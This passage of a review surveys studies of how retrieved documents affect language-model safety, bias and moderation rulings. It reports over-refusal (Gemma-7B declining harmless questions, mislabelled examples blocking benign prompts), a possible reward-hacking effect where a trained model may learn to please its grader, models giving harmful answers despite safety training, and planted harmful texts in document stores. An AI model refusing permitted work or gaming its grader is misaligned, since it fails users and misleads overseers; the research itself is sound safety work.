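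The articles on the same topic are the closest match to An and colleagues' safe documents, but the results were much milder. Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Ministral 3 gave about as many harmful answers as without documents, or fewer. Phi-4 gave slightly more, though very few overall. Only Qwen2.5 clearly became more harmful. In one case, it refused a question without documents, but when given articles on the topic, it noted that they lacked the information and then gave a harmful answer anyway. This is the second of An and colleagues' patterns.

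The researchers also measured accuracy, meaning how often an answer conveyed the specific information in a reference answer. This is separate from the harm ratings because an answer can be accurate or harmful without being both.

| Model | No documents | With the answer | On the topic | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
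| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

These percentages are higher than the harm rates. Some of the accurate answers that the judges passed described historical events, and others came with a note that the information was for education only. Indira Saravanan and Fraser think the judges should have flagged many of the answers about historical events.

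Llama and Phi were the safest models, even though they could find answers in documents. On a separate set of harmless questions, they scored 88% and 92% when a document contained the answer. Safety training probably explains much of why they scored far lower on harmful questions, although 42% of those questions had an article with only part of the answer. For Qwen, articles on the topic raised the harm ratings but barely changed accuracy, which suggests that much of the added harmful material was something other than the reference answer.

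### Refusal and abstention as measures of safety

Random articles gave the safest results partly because they contained nothing the models could use to answer the questions. When Phi-4 was asked a harmful question about the contents of a book without being given any documents, it refused and explained that the request was dangerous. When given random articles, it abstained, replying that the articles were about gardening and didn't mention the book. A test that counts only harmful answers scores both responses as fully safe.

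The difference between abstaining and refusing matters when the document store changes. The health service's chatbot may decline a dangerous question about medicines only because no leaflet covers it, and it may start answering once a pharmacist adds a detailed prescribing manual. A refusal should depend on the request, not on the documents. The best test of refusal is therefore the condition, among the four, in which the documents contain the answer.

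A model can also look safe because it is bad at the task. Gemma-7B was one of the safest models in An and colleagues' study, but it declined to answer 22.2% of harmless questions whose answers were in the passages. Every other model declined less than 5%. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) reports the same problem in other languages, where non-harmful answers were often evasions or unusable text.

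Counting refusals is also an imperfect way to measure safety. Indira Saravanan and Fraser used a language model to sort apparent refusals by their reason. Two people checked 100 of them and agreed with the model about 85% of the time. In nearly all the other cases, they thought the response wasn't a refusal, because the model being tested had apologized for lacking documents and then answered from general knowledge. Many responses that weren't refusals were harmless. For example, when asked how to intercept network traffic, Phi-4 explained how to protect a network.

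### Automated judges that disagree

The measured harm rates also depend on which model judges the answers. Indira Saravanan and Fraser used three judges: LlamaGuard 3 from Meta, ShieldGemma from Google and WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.66 between LlamaGuard and WildGuard, but only 0.47 and 0.48 between ShieldGemma and the other two.

Their overall rates were fairly close, with LlamaGuard flagging 14% of all answers, ShieldGemma 17% and WildGuard 20%. The averages hide large differences between subjects:

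| Subject of question | LlamaGuard | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Assault | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |

ShieldGemma applied policies on dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual content, but none on fraud. A two-out-of-three vote doesn't fully correct for this gap, because an answer involving fraud will almost always need both other judges to flag it before it counts as harmful. The vote therefore probably counts too few harmful answers. The three judges' verdicts still followed broadly the same pattern across models and conditions, so the ranking of the conditions is more trustworthy than any single rate.

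An and colleagues relied on one judge for answers. It disagreed with a second judge 15% of the time, which is more than most of the increases they report. Random errors alone wouldn't create an increase, but the errors may differ with and without documents, because a flat refusal is much easier to judge than a summary of an encyclopedia passage about crime.

### Where the two studies agree and clash

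Both studies found that a document containing the harmful answer makes a harmful response far more likely, and that harmless documents can make at least some models less safe. In both, the models that were safest without retrieval were mostly also the safest with it. Qwen was an exception, ranking third of five in safety without documents but last with documents that contained the answer or were on the topic.

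In An and colleagues' study, safe documents made most models more likely to give harmful answers. In RAG-Safety-Bench, documents without the answer clearly had this effect on one model in five. The studies tested different models, but that is unlikely to fully explain the gap, because even closely related models behaved differently. With safe documents, Llama-3-8B's rate of harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 7.9% in An and colleagues' study, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed near or below its starting rate in RAG-Safety-Bench.

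A third comparison, in *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025), used 919 harmful questions from one of An and colleagues' two sources. It also used a keyword search of Wikipedia, but with different models and a different judge. Retrieval raised the rate of harmful answers for all four models, from 16.2% to 44.3% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 5.9% to 9.9% for a version of Mistral NeMo. Three of the four were Qwen models, and the comparison didn't separate safe documents from unsafe ones. Even so, the increase doesn't seem to depend on An and colleagues' models or judge.

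The conflicting results more likely come from differences in the questions. Those in RAG-Safety-Bench require specific facts from a specific article, so a model can detect that the facts are missing and abstain. The benchmark excludes requests to write harmful content and requests for legal or medical advice. An and colleagues' questions include open-ended requests for guides and speeches, which a model can answer by reworking material from almost any passage on the subject.

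The two studies also define a harmless document differently. Indira Saravanan and Fraser discarded a question if its supposedly answer-free articles contained even part of the answer. An and colleagues made only a yes-or-no judgement, so some of their safe sets may have contained parts of an answer. Running the same models and judges on both sets of questions would show how much each difference matters.

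### Search agents

A search agent, the model in an agentic RAG system, could in principle avoid the problem by not searching. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared five models on their own, as agents with access to Wikipedia, and as agents with access to the web. This table gives the results on 200 harmful prompts. Another model scored each answer's safety from 1 to 5, with 5 the safest.

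| Model | Refused: alone / Wikipedia / web | Safety score: alone / Wikipedia / web |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 96% / 68% / 55% | 4.91 / 4.27 / 4.14 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 98% / 86% / 88% | 4.96 / 4.81 / 4.88 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 98% / 79% / 78% | 4.93 / 4.51 / 4.60 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 95% / 81% / 79% | 4.81 / 4.29 / 4.57 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% / 85% / 89% | 4.93 / 4.76 / 4.73 |

Refusals fell much more than safety scores did. A score of 4 still means an answer is free of harmful content, so many of the lost refusals probably became harmless answers. However, an average can hide a few very dangerous answers. Qwen refused clearly less often with the web than with Wikipedia, but the other four models did not. Safety scores fell further on a second test, which used 250 harmful tasks. GPT-4o-mini's score, for instance, fell from 4.59 without retrieval to 4.10 with Wikipedia.

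The abstract makes the stronger claim that agents are often less safe than models whose refusal training has been deliberately removed. This claim is based largely on the paper's tests of stereotypes. On the two tests of harmful requests, none of the main agents refused less often than the model with its refusals removed, although an extra version of Llama with embedding search did.

Yu and colleagues also varied the number of searches and documents with Llama 3.2 3B. One search that returned one document noticeably reduced refusals, and up to four searches with ten documents each reduced them only slightly more. An and colleagues also found an effect from a single document, but in their study more documents made it worse. When Yu and colleagues tuned the search so that it found about three times as many of the right documents on a separate test, safety scores improved slightly at best.

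Adding Wikipedia lowered refusal rates less in larger models. On the 200 prompts, the smallest Gemma 3 model, with one billion parameters, refused 99% without Wikipedia and 68% with it, while the largest, with 27 billion, refused 100% and 94%. On the harder tasks, the largest model's refusal rate still fell from 91% to 70%.

Letting the model decide whether to search seems to help. On another set of 313 harmful requests, Zhan and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B gave harmful answers to 14.3% without retrieval, 51.0% when the system always added documents, and 27.3% as an agent that could choose whether to search.

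### Newer commercial models

Most of these models are small or old. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because sending them the questions would break the providers' terms of service. In the newest test with commercial models, from October 2026, Nawal and colleagues gave models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a web page that directly helps with it. The model could decline to open the page, or open it and then refuse the request.

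In English, Claude Haiku 4.5 opened 21% of the pages and gave a harmful answer after 44% of those. Claude Sonnet 4 opened 49% and gave a harmful answer after 21% of those. Multiplying the two rates gives a harmful answer to about 10% of requests for both models, compared with about 22% for GPT-4.1 and 29% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Haiku avoided harmful answers mainly by not opening the page, which the final answers alone would not show.

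These rates can't be compared directly with An and colleagues' finding for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Every page here was harmful by design, 80 of the requests concerned copyright, and the figures have no baseline without retrieval. The commercial models also date from 2025. None of the experiments covers the strongest models of 2026, so the effect of harmless documents on those models is unknown.

### Filtering documents and training models

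An operator who worries about dangerous passages can filter them out during retrieval. Yang, Zheng and colleagues, in *ShieldRAG*, train the retriever to rate each document's safety as well as its relevance, and rank documents by

relevance + λ × safety

where λ sets how much safety counts. Documents that look too toxic are dropped altogether. Examples of toxic text are scarce, so the researchers have one model rewrite toxic passages as harmless ones and train a second model to reverse the process. The second model then produces new toxic examples, and the safety rating improves by learning to catch them.

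One test of ShieldRAG used a document store in which planted harmful texts made up 0.05% of the content. A standard retriever ranked a planted text first for 85% of ordinary search-engine questions, while ShieldRAG never did. With ShieldRAG, the share of Llama 3 answers that were harmful or were refusals fell from 83% to 1%. Refusals counted as failures because the questions were innocent.

ShieldRAG therefore works well when the document store is contaminated, but harmless documents that lead to harmful answers are a different problem. Zhan and colleagues tested a document filter on this second problem, using a version of Qwen2.5 7B that they trained to search well. Removing unsafe documents lowered its rate of harmful answers only from 36.3% to 35.2%, about as small a drop as one would expect from An and colleagues' figures. Blocking unsafe search queries did slightly better, lowering the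 rate to 31.1%.

Filters can also check the question and the answer. Some look up written rules, but many are language models. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) found that attaching harmless documents changed language-model filters' verdicts on about 11% of questions and 8% of answers.

Another simple measure is to tell the agent to consider safety before it searches and again before it answers. In Yu and colleagues' tests on the 200 prompts, this instruction raised the refusal rate of the Llama agent with Wikipedia from 86% to 97%, but lowered GPT-4o-mini's from 85% to 76%.

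Safety training for the search task itself had a much larger effect. Zhan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on a mixture of ordinary questions and 12,204 harmful requests, with rewards for correct answers, safe and helpful responses, and safe search queries. Its rate of harmful answers on the 313 requests fell to 0.2%, and its accuracy on trivia questions stayed at 54.9%. The same method reduced a smaller Qwen model's rate of harmful answers from 63.5% to 15.0%. GPT-OSS-20B both supplied the safety rewards and graded the final answers, so some of the improvement may come from learning to write answers that GPT-OSS-20B rates highly. The trained 7B model also searched for only 4.9% of the harmful requests, compared with 68.6% for the version trained only to search well, so it had no documents to draw on for most of them.

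## Experiments on neutrality and bias

Using harmless and balanced documents doesn't guarantee harmless and balanced answers. Balance is harder to test than harm because people disagree about what a balanced answer looks like.

### Three standards of neutrality

An answer can give every view equal space, give each view space in proportion to how many people hold it, or weight the views by the evidence for them. The health service's chatbot might be asked whether the law should allow assisted dying, which is contested, or whether vaccines cause autism, which is settled because large studies have found that they don't. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of the public wants assisted dying to be legal and 10% believes that vaccines cause autism.

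| Standard | Should the law allow assisted dying? | Do vaccines cause autism? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal space | Half the answer for each side | Half the answer for a false claim |
| Proportion to support | 70% for, 30% against | 10% of the answer for a false claim |
| Weight by evidence | Facts about how existing laws work, but no way to choose between values | A plain "no", with the claim included only to explain why it is wrong |

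The argument for equal space is that it protects unpopular views and that anyone can check it by counting. The operator doesn't have to judge who is right, but does have to decide which views qualify for equal space.

Giving each view space in proportion to its support keeps a tiny group from getting half the answer, and it accurately shows what people think. But the result depends heavily on whose support counts. Among doctors, support for the autism claim is close to zero. Proportional space also leaves little room for a minority that happens to be right.

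Weighting by evidence is the only one of the three that protects accuracy. But someone has to judge the evidence, and evidence alone can't determine how much a person's autonomy matters compared with protecting vulnerable patients.

Wikipedia's neutrality policy combines two of these standards by giving each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. *Improving Neutral Point-of-View Generation with Data- and Parameter-Efficient RL*, a 2025 paper on training models to write neutrally, treats that policy as perhaps the closest earlier work.

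Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions*, argue that the goal should depend on the question. More documents should narrow the answer to a single figure when someone asks for the US corporate tax rate, but an answer about what small business owners think of tax policy should preserve the range of opinion. Only one of the 36 RAG test sets they surveyed tested how well a system summarizes opinions.

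This helps with clear cases, but someone still has to decide which questions are matters of opinion. A campaigner who persuades the operator that vaccine safety is one of them gets more space without offering new evidence.

### How a mixed store produces a one-sided answer

Suppose the store holds 100 equally relevant documents on assisted dying, 80 in favour of legalization and 20 against, and the system draws five at random. The chance that all five are in favour is

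(80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.32

When one in five documents in the store is against, about 32% of five-document draws omit the minority view entirely. Only 42% match the store's proportions by containing exactly one document against, and 26% contain two or more. Drawing ten documents reduces the chance of omission to about 10%. Even when the store is evenly split, five-document draws split 4 to 1 or 5 to 0 about 36% of the time.

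A real retriever usually returns the same five passages whenever someone asks the same question, rather than drawing at random, so if it misses the minority view, everyone who uses that wording gets a one-sided set. It may also consistently favour one side. Agrawal and colleagues cite two earlier tests of this. In PIR, about 58.5% of retrieved material supported the claim in question, and in BERDS, retrievers found every perspective in only 40% of cases.

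The standard way to diversify search results is maximal marginal relevance, which avoids passages similar to those already chosen. Agrawal and colleagues point out that this can exclude an opposing view. Passages for and against assisted dying may use nearly the same words, so their embeddings are close together and the method may drop one of them.

Other methods address viewpoints directly. *DIVERGE* (2026) writes a separate search query for each viewpoint, and *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) re-ranks any retriever's results to control political or gender bias. However, separate queries don't always find different views. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) searched Google for opposite claims, such as "aspartame is safe" and "aspartame is harmful", and the two sets of results overlapped considerably.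 Searching once per viewpoint also applies the equal-space standard, which would bring anti-vaccine pages into an answer about autism.

Agrawal and colleagues instead tried to make the retrieved opinions match the mix of opinions in the whole store. Before indexing, a language model reads each document and records the topics the document gives an opinion on, how positive and how strong each opinion is, and some details about the writer. They tested this with 105 questions on a forum for online sellers and on reviews of three hotels. Each opinion got a score from −30 to +30, and they measured how far, on average, the retrieved scores would have to move to match the spread of scores in the whole store. This distance fell from 8.87 to 7.24 on the forum and from 15.31 to 9.17 for one hotel. Five people who compared forum answers without knowing which system wrote them preferred the new system's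 answers 79.2% of the time.

However, the forum passages then came from a narrower range of businesses, covering 68.1% of the revenue bands on average, down from 78.3%. Matching the spread of opinion did not ensure a representative mix of people, and the people who post on a forum may not be typical sellers.

### Stereotypes and cleaned datasets

An early and much-discussed result on bias comes from Hu, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch*. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama models on three tasks:

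- predicting from a student's background whether a reading score was high or low, with gender as the sensitive attribute
- answering questions from BBQ, a test of eleven kinds of social bias
- continuing a conversation that mentions someone's identity, with a separate program scoring the toxicity of the reply.

The retrieved documents were examples from the same datasets, and the researchers cleaned them to three levels. At the level with no cleaning, they varied the share of unfair examples from 0% to 100%. Making 20% of the examples unfair was enough to produce biased answers, and larger shares generally made the bias worse.

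Partial cleaning left every example in one category fair but those in another unfair. GPT-4o became less fair on several race-related categories when the examples about nationality, sexual orientation or gender identity were biased. But its bias about physical appearance and social class sometimes decreased when the examples in other categories were unfair. GPT-4o-mini didn't show the same pattern as GPT-4o. With at most 100 examples per category, some of these differences may be due to chance.

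Even after full cleaning, with no unfair examples left, all four models were less fair on the reading task than without retrieval. The GPT models were also less fair on most BBQ categories, including age and gender.

Hu and colleagues explain the BBQ result by a fall in "I don't know" answers. Some BBQ questions can't be answered from the text. A text might mention only that a grandfather and his grandson were booking a taxi by phone, and then ask which of them was bad with technology. The right answer is that the text doesn't settle it. For such questions, the bias score is

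(1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped share − 1)

where the stereotyped share is the fraction of definite answers that match the stereotype. Suppose that share is 75%. If accuracy falls from 90% to 80% because the model guesses more often, the score doubles from 0.05 to 0.10, although the guesses are no more stereotyped than before. Joren and colleagues also found that documents make models less likely to abstain. The cleaned documents may have encouraged guessing, because they gave definite answers to very similar questions.

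The reading result is weaker evidence. The cleaned examples seem to have kept the students' real scores, and girls outscored boys on that exam, so even the fully cleaned data probably contained a difference between the groups. A model that learned this difference would do worse on one of the fairness measures, which requires equal rates of predicted high scores for both sexes.

Later studies disagree about whether retrieval increases social bias. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) found that stereotyped documents amplified bias in 16 models, including models with little bias of their own. In *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, Parihar and Cheng (2026) found that retrieval from a range of document collections reduced bias across more than 13 types, though asking the model to reason step by step increased it. The 2025 study deliberately retrieved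 stereotypes, which may explain much of the disagreement. Neither study shows that retrieval generally makes models less fair.

Hu and colleagues also found that a simple step, having another model summarize the unfair documents first, reduced toxicity on the conversation task more than re-ranking the documents or rewriting the query did.

### One article each from the left, centre and right

Political slant is harder to remove than a stereotype because every sentence in a slanted text may be true. In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the documents meet the equal-space standard. They wrote 1,907 questions about US news and gave models one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning article for each question. They divided the articles' relevant content into single facts and labelled a fact as slanted if only one side reported it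 and including it could sway a reader. People agreed only moderately on these labels, and an automated labeller applied them to the full set.

In many cases, models repeated more than half of the slanted facts. Llama-2-7B repeated 55% of those from the left, 57% from the centre and 60% from the right, compared with 48% of the other facts. These averages cover somewhat different sets of questions, but they suggest that giving a model all three articles doesn't filter out the slant.

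The models showed little sign of a consistent lean toward one party. Four repeated more slanted facts from the right than from the centre, but none of the differences, which ranged from 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points, was statistically significant. On a subset of 500 questions, newer and larger models did no better. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 repeated a larger share of slanted facts from all three sides than the 8-billion version did, by 3 to 8 points.

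Lai and colleagues also tried four ways to reduce the slant, including instructions to be neutral and extra training on preferred answers. They conclude that these methods worked mainly by making models say less. After one kind of training, slanted facts fell from 7.9% to 2.6% of the content of Llama-2's answers, while its coverage of the other facts fell from 45% to 23%.

But their figures are inconsistent. The same training raised the share of slanted facts that Llama-2 repeated from 51–58% to 57–63%, depending on the side. If more slanted facts went into shorter answers, they should have made up a larger part of each answer, but the reported part fell to a third of what it had been. The experiment therefore gives no clear evidence that any of the methods removed slant, and it is uncertain why their scores changed.

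### Which evidence models find convincing

When documents conflict, a model that must give one answer has to favour some of them over others. Wan and colleagues studied this with yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave each model many pairs of real web paragraphs, one supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", and counted how often its answer matched each paragraph. They also edited paragraphs to see which edits changed the result.

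Relevance to the question mattered most. Adding a line at the top of a paragraph stating which question it addressed made the models' answers agree with it substantially more often. Adding scientific references or rewriting the text in a neutral tone had no effect or made agreement less frequent. These models, from 2023, were therefore poor at weighting views by evidence. A campaign group's page written around the exact question may influence an answer more than a careful review that mentions the subject in passing.

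Wan and colleagues did not show models where the paragraphs came from. Later experiments did, and the source mattered. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting facts about invented people and places, each attributed to an invented source. Most models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media accounts.

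Repetition could overturn this preference. When the researchers showed a social media account's claim twice, all 13 models favored that claim over a government source's, and the probabilities of their answers shifted by 30 percentage points on average. The second copy came from the same account, so it added no evidence. Naming two accounts above a single copy of the claim shifted the probabilities by only about 6 points. An instruction to ignore repetition helped but usually wasn't enough.

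Duplicates are a problem for any store that aims to give views space in proportion to their support. If 80 documents favour one view but 60 of them reprint the same press release, the store exaggerates that view's support, and a model given several copies exaggerates it further. Removing duplicates corrects the first error and much of the second. Schuster and colleagues caution that this is harder in a real store than in their experiment, because it matters who is repeating the claim.

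Models also favour some real outlets over others. In Khan, Amani and colleagues' *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), twelve models chose between news stories with the same content but different outlet names. Several models, especially the larger ones, consistently favoured certain outlets. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its usual name, but only 53% of the time under its social media handle.

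When models chose between real left, right and centre articles, the outlet again influenced their choice more than the content did. This may explain why earlier studies found that models recommend left-leaning news. Telling models to ignore the source had little effect. *Media Source Matters More Than Content* (Dai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about the news articles that models cite.

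An operator could remove outlet names from the passages before the model reads them. This would prevent the model from favouring outlets by name, but it would also remove a useful clue about reliability, and Wan and colleagues' results suggest that models judge reliability badly from the text alone.

### Who chooses the trusted sources

A whitelist is meant to exclude unreliable sources, but critics can object that choosing whom to trust is itself partisan. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) shows why this objection is serious. The study tested a publicly funded Icelandic service that answers questions about the European Union. Iceland had scheduled a referendum for August 2026 on whether to resume talks about joining.

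Five social science students with a background in EU affairs reviewed the answers. They flagged at least one source as untrustworthy or irrelevant in 65 of the 187 answers based on web searches (35%). They flagged 27% of the citations to one broadcaster that openly opposes the EU. They also flagged both of the cited outlets with nationalist-leaning audiences.

A voter who opposes EU membership could reasonably suspect that such reviewers would remove one side of the debate, and Einarsson and colleagues acknowledge that people might see the reviewers as pro-EU. The reviewers were supposed to judge editorial quality, not political position, and many of their comments objected to opinion pieces or second-hand reports. But they could flag the service's own articles only for being out of date, so the experiment couldn't have revealed political slant in the vetted collection.

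Einarsson and colleagues warn that an approved list concentrates editorial power in whoever maintains it, an objection that applies beyond Iceland. Schuster and colleagues argue that no ranking of sources is right in every context. Interest groups can capture institutions, and members of a marginalized group may know more about their own situation than an official body does.

Declining to choose sources doesn't make a system neutral, however, because the search engine and the model then determine which ones are cited. The Icelandic system's web answers cited outlets whose readers leaned right by 17 percentage points, compared with about zero for the population, and never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source. A nearly identical setup, run a few days later with a different output format, showed no such lean and cited RÚV 50 times. *How LLMs Fail to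 Support Fact-Checking* (2025), by contrast, found that ChatGPT and Claude mostly cited left-leaning outlets. Because nobody decided on these preferences, there are no stated reasons for readers to challenge.

Published selection rules at least give readers something to challenge. For example, a rule might exclude opinion pieces as sources for factual claims, whichever side they support. In the Icelandic experiment, every complaint that the news site Vísir was untrustworthy concerned an opinion piece by a member of the public. Such a rule would exclude those pieces and keep Vísir's reporting. An opponent of the EU could then demand the removal of any pro-EU opinion pieces the operator had let through.

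Public rules can be neutrally worded and still affect one side more. If most outlets on one side are too small to employ an editor, a rule that requires one will exclude most of that side's outlets. Readers can discover this only if the operator also publishes which sources each rule excludes. Public rules also don't settle which standard of neutrality to use, although they let readers see which one the operator chose.

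The rules also have to control what the system retrieves. In the Icelandic experiment, putting a list of trusted sites in the model's instructions raised those sites' share of citations only from 12% to 21%. Even strict enforcement wouldn't ensure balance, because an answer can present one side even if every source meets the rules. Einarsson and colleagues therefore recommend that reviewers also judge the balance of each complete answer.

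## Storing rules and precedents to make ethical judgements consistent

A system may apply a published rule differently from one case to the next. One way to try to make its decisions consistent is to put the norms in the context store, so that the model reads the relevant ones before each decision. The store may hold written policies, general ethical guidelines, or past cases with their rulings.

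### Why norms are harder to retrieve than facts

A passage that states a fact usually answers the question by itself. The current leaflet states that patients may eat before a cholesterol test, and the chatbot only has to repeat it. When the passage states a norm, the model must still work out whether it applies to the case. Suppose a mother asks for her sixteen-year-old's blood results because he is away at camp and she is worried. Before the model can apply the rule against disclosure, it must determine that the teenager hasn't consented and that no exception applies.

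Stored rules also need a different quality standard from factual documents such as leaflets, which are wrong if they misdescribe the world. A rule is wrong for the operator's purposes if the operator never adopted it, has since replaced it, or has another rule that contradicts it.

Norms are also harder to retrieve than facts. Han, Yeom and Kim (2026), in *IREA*, call the two tasks normative and factual RAG. A factual question often shares names and terms with the right document, but a long story about a friend's slights may share hardly a word with a rule about avoiding disrespectful people. On a set of 1,466 moral dilemmas, each with a matching rule, a standard embedding search put the right rule in the top ten only 49% of the time. The researchers then had a language model rewrite every story and rule as a situation and a behaviour, which raised the figure to 66%. On a second set, about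 norms in different cultures, the same method raised it from 71% to 91%.

Finding the right rule doesn't always improve the judgement much. Another model had written each rule in the first set from the story itself, so the rules may have revealed the answers. In a fairer test, Han and colleagues used 2,000 rules from a separate collection. Qwen2.5 7B was correct 58% of the time without rules, 63% with one rule and 66% with ten. GPT-4o-mini was correct 71% of the time without rules, 66% with one and 72% with ten. With the standard search, it never did better than it had without rules. As with facts, the model that judged better on its own gained less.

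### One post, from search to ruling

Suppose the health service also runs an online forum for patients. Its policy bans threats against staff but allows harsh criticism. A patient posts, "The receptionist at Hill Road is a dragon. Will no knight come and slay her?" The post is probably a joke, but it calls for killing someone readers could identify.

The system computes an embedding for the post and searches the past cases. It retrieves the two closest posts that moderators removed and the two closest that they allowed:

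- Removed: "Somebody should slap that receptionist." It encourages violence against an identifiable person.
- Removed: "I know what time she leaves work." It implies a threat.
- Allowed: "They guard the doctors like dragons guard gold." It criticizes without threatening anyone.
- Allowed: "I could have murdered the hold music." It is a figure of speech and has no human target.

A second search finds the policy's passage on threats. The model receives the post, the four cases and the passage, with an instruction to give a verdict and cite what it is based on. It might decide to remove the post and cite the first case, because the post in that case also invited others to hurt one employee.

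The citation gives the patient something to dispute. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), which proposes a body of "AI case law", points out that people could argue that the cited precedent differs from their case or was a bad decision. The patient could argue that nobody takes an appeal to knights literally. If a moderator agrees, the service restores the post and stores it as an allowed case, which it will probably retrieve when someone posts another dragon joke.

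### Meta's library of labelled examples

*Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration of this approach at Meta. The system labels text prompts, such as those people give to image generators, as safe or unsafe.

To build the library, the researchers started with 61,128 labelled prompts, grouped by concept. For each concept, software divided the safe prompts into seven clusters and kept the most central prompt from each, then did the same for the unsafe prompts. This left 7,050 examples. A large language model wrote a short explanation for each label. When a new prompt arrives, the system retrieves the two nearest safe examples and the two nearest unsafe ones, and a smaller model that the researchers trained for the task gives the verdict.

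If the system misjudges a prompt, an operator can add it to the library with the correct label. The researchers estimate that this fix takes effect within minutes to hours, while retraining takes days to weeks. They tested this by adding examples in bulk rather than one correction at a time. The table shows results on two outside test sets, I2P++ and Unsafe Diffusion. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the system ranks unsafe prompts above safe ones. Each figure is an average over the original prompts and eight disguised versions, such as prompts with typos or extra spaces.

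| Examples added to the original 7,050 | I2P++ | Unsafe Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.235 | 0.914 |
| 212 | 0.501 | 0.959 |
| 425 | 0.554 | 0.963 |
| 850 | 0.577 | 0.964 |
| 1,691 | 0.677 | 0.974 |

The researchers conclude that performance grows with the size of the library, but the added examples came from the same two collections as the test prompts, so the gain may come more from their similarity to the prompts than from their number. The first 212 added examples enlarged the library by only 3% but produced 60% of the improvement on I2P++. The system averaged 0.303 on I2P++ with no examples, so the original 7,050, which matched the prompts poorly, seem to have made it worse.

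The researchers also reversed every label in the library and removed the explanations. More than 99% of the safe prompts then changed from "safe" to "unsafe", but only 12% of the unsafe prompts changed to "safe". They attribute the difference to the model's earlier safety training. An entry wrongly marked "unsafe" could therefore block many harmless prompts, while one wrongly marked "safe" would let few dangerous ones through.

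The paper's examples suggest that the library contained bad labels. It marks a sentence about a surgeon's steady hand performing delicate surgery as unsafe, on the grounds that it might encourage self-harm, but marks a nearly identical sentence about a surgeon's confident hand as safe. Another entry marks a line about a bearded old man telling tales of his youth as unsafe, and contains a software error message instead of an explanation. A system that faithfully copies such entries will treat similar cases differently.

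Stored examples can also strengthen a chatbot's refusals. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* that a few examples of safe replies to a new kind of trick prompt make that kind of prompt much less effective, without retraining the chatbot.

### Retrieving a hate-speech policy

An operator can store the policy instead of the cases. Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025), in *Classification is a RAG problem*, tested a system that retrieves passages from a detailed hate-speech policy and decides whether a post violates the policy. The system also identifies the type and target of the hate and explains its decision. The researchers work for Contextual AI, the company that offers the system.

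They first used HateCheck, a standard set of 3,728 test posts. They measured the F1 score, which is high only if a system catches most hateful posts and flags few others. The policy system scored 0.988. OpenAI's moderation service, set to detect only hate, scored 0.996 without using the policy. Meta's LlamaGuard scored at best 0.936, and Google's Perspective at best 0.864.

The researchers then extended protection to Trump voters, homeless people and furries (a subculture whose members identify with animal characters) simply by adding them to the policy's list of protected groups. On 1,380 new posts, the policy system scored 0.972. With only their hate categories switched on, OpenAI's service scored 0.923, LlamaGuard 0.420 and Perspective 0.143. These services didn't have the new rule, so low scores show only that their built-in definitions differ from it. With all its categories switched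 on, OpenAI's service scored 0.968, so catching these posts hardly required a change of policy.

Removing protection is a harder test, because the model has to allow posts that it would otherwise probably condemn. Willats and colleagues took each of the three groups off the list in turn, and the system correctly allowed between 97% and 99% of the posts about that group. However, the system also caught fewer hateful posts about Trump voters, whom neither of the edits responsible mentioned. The share it caught fell from 94% to 86% when the researchers took furries off the list, and to 85% when they took homeless people off. They suspect that overlapping definitions or wording in the policy caused the drops.

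All the posts came from templates with a group's name filled in, and real posts vary much more. The study also didn't compare retrieval with giving the model the whole policy, which would be practical when the policy is short.

### Past cases and their rulings

Written rules leave room for interpretation, and past decisions may show how a community interprets them. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, compared the two with five groups and communities. In four of them, decisions based on past cases were significantly more accurate than those based on written guidelines, by 16 to 23 percentage points when people decided and 21 to 33 when language models did.

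A past case contains both facts and a ruling, and either could influence the next decision. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes a similar division in law, where a case's holding supplies a rule for later cases and its facts show how to apply that rule. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed the two parts separately in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*. They paraphrased nine public policies on refunds, warranties and similar claims, and wrote 65 requests that were close calls for the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They gave models each request with three near-copies of it as past cases.

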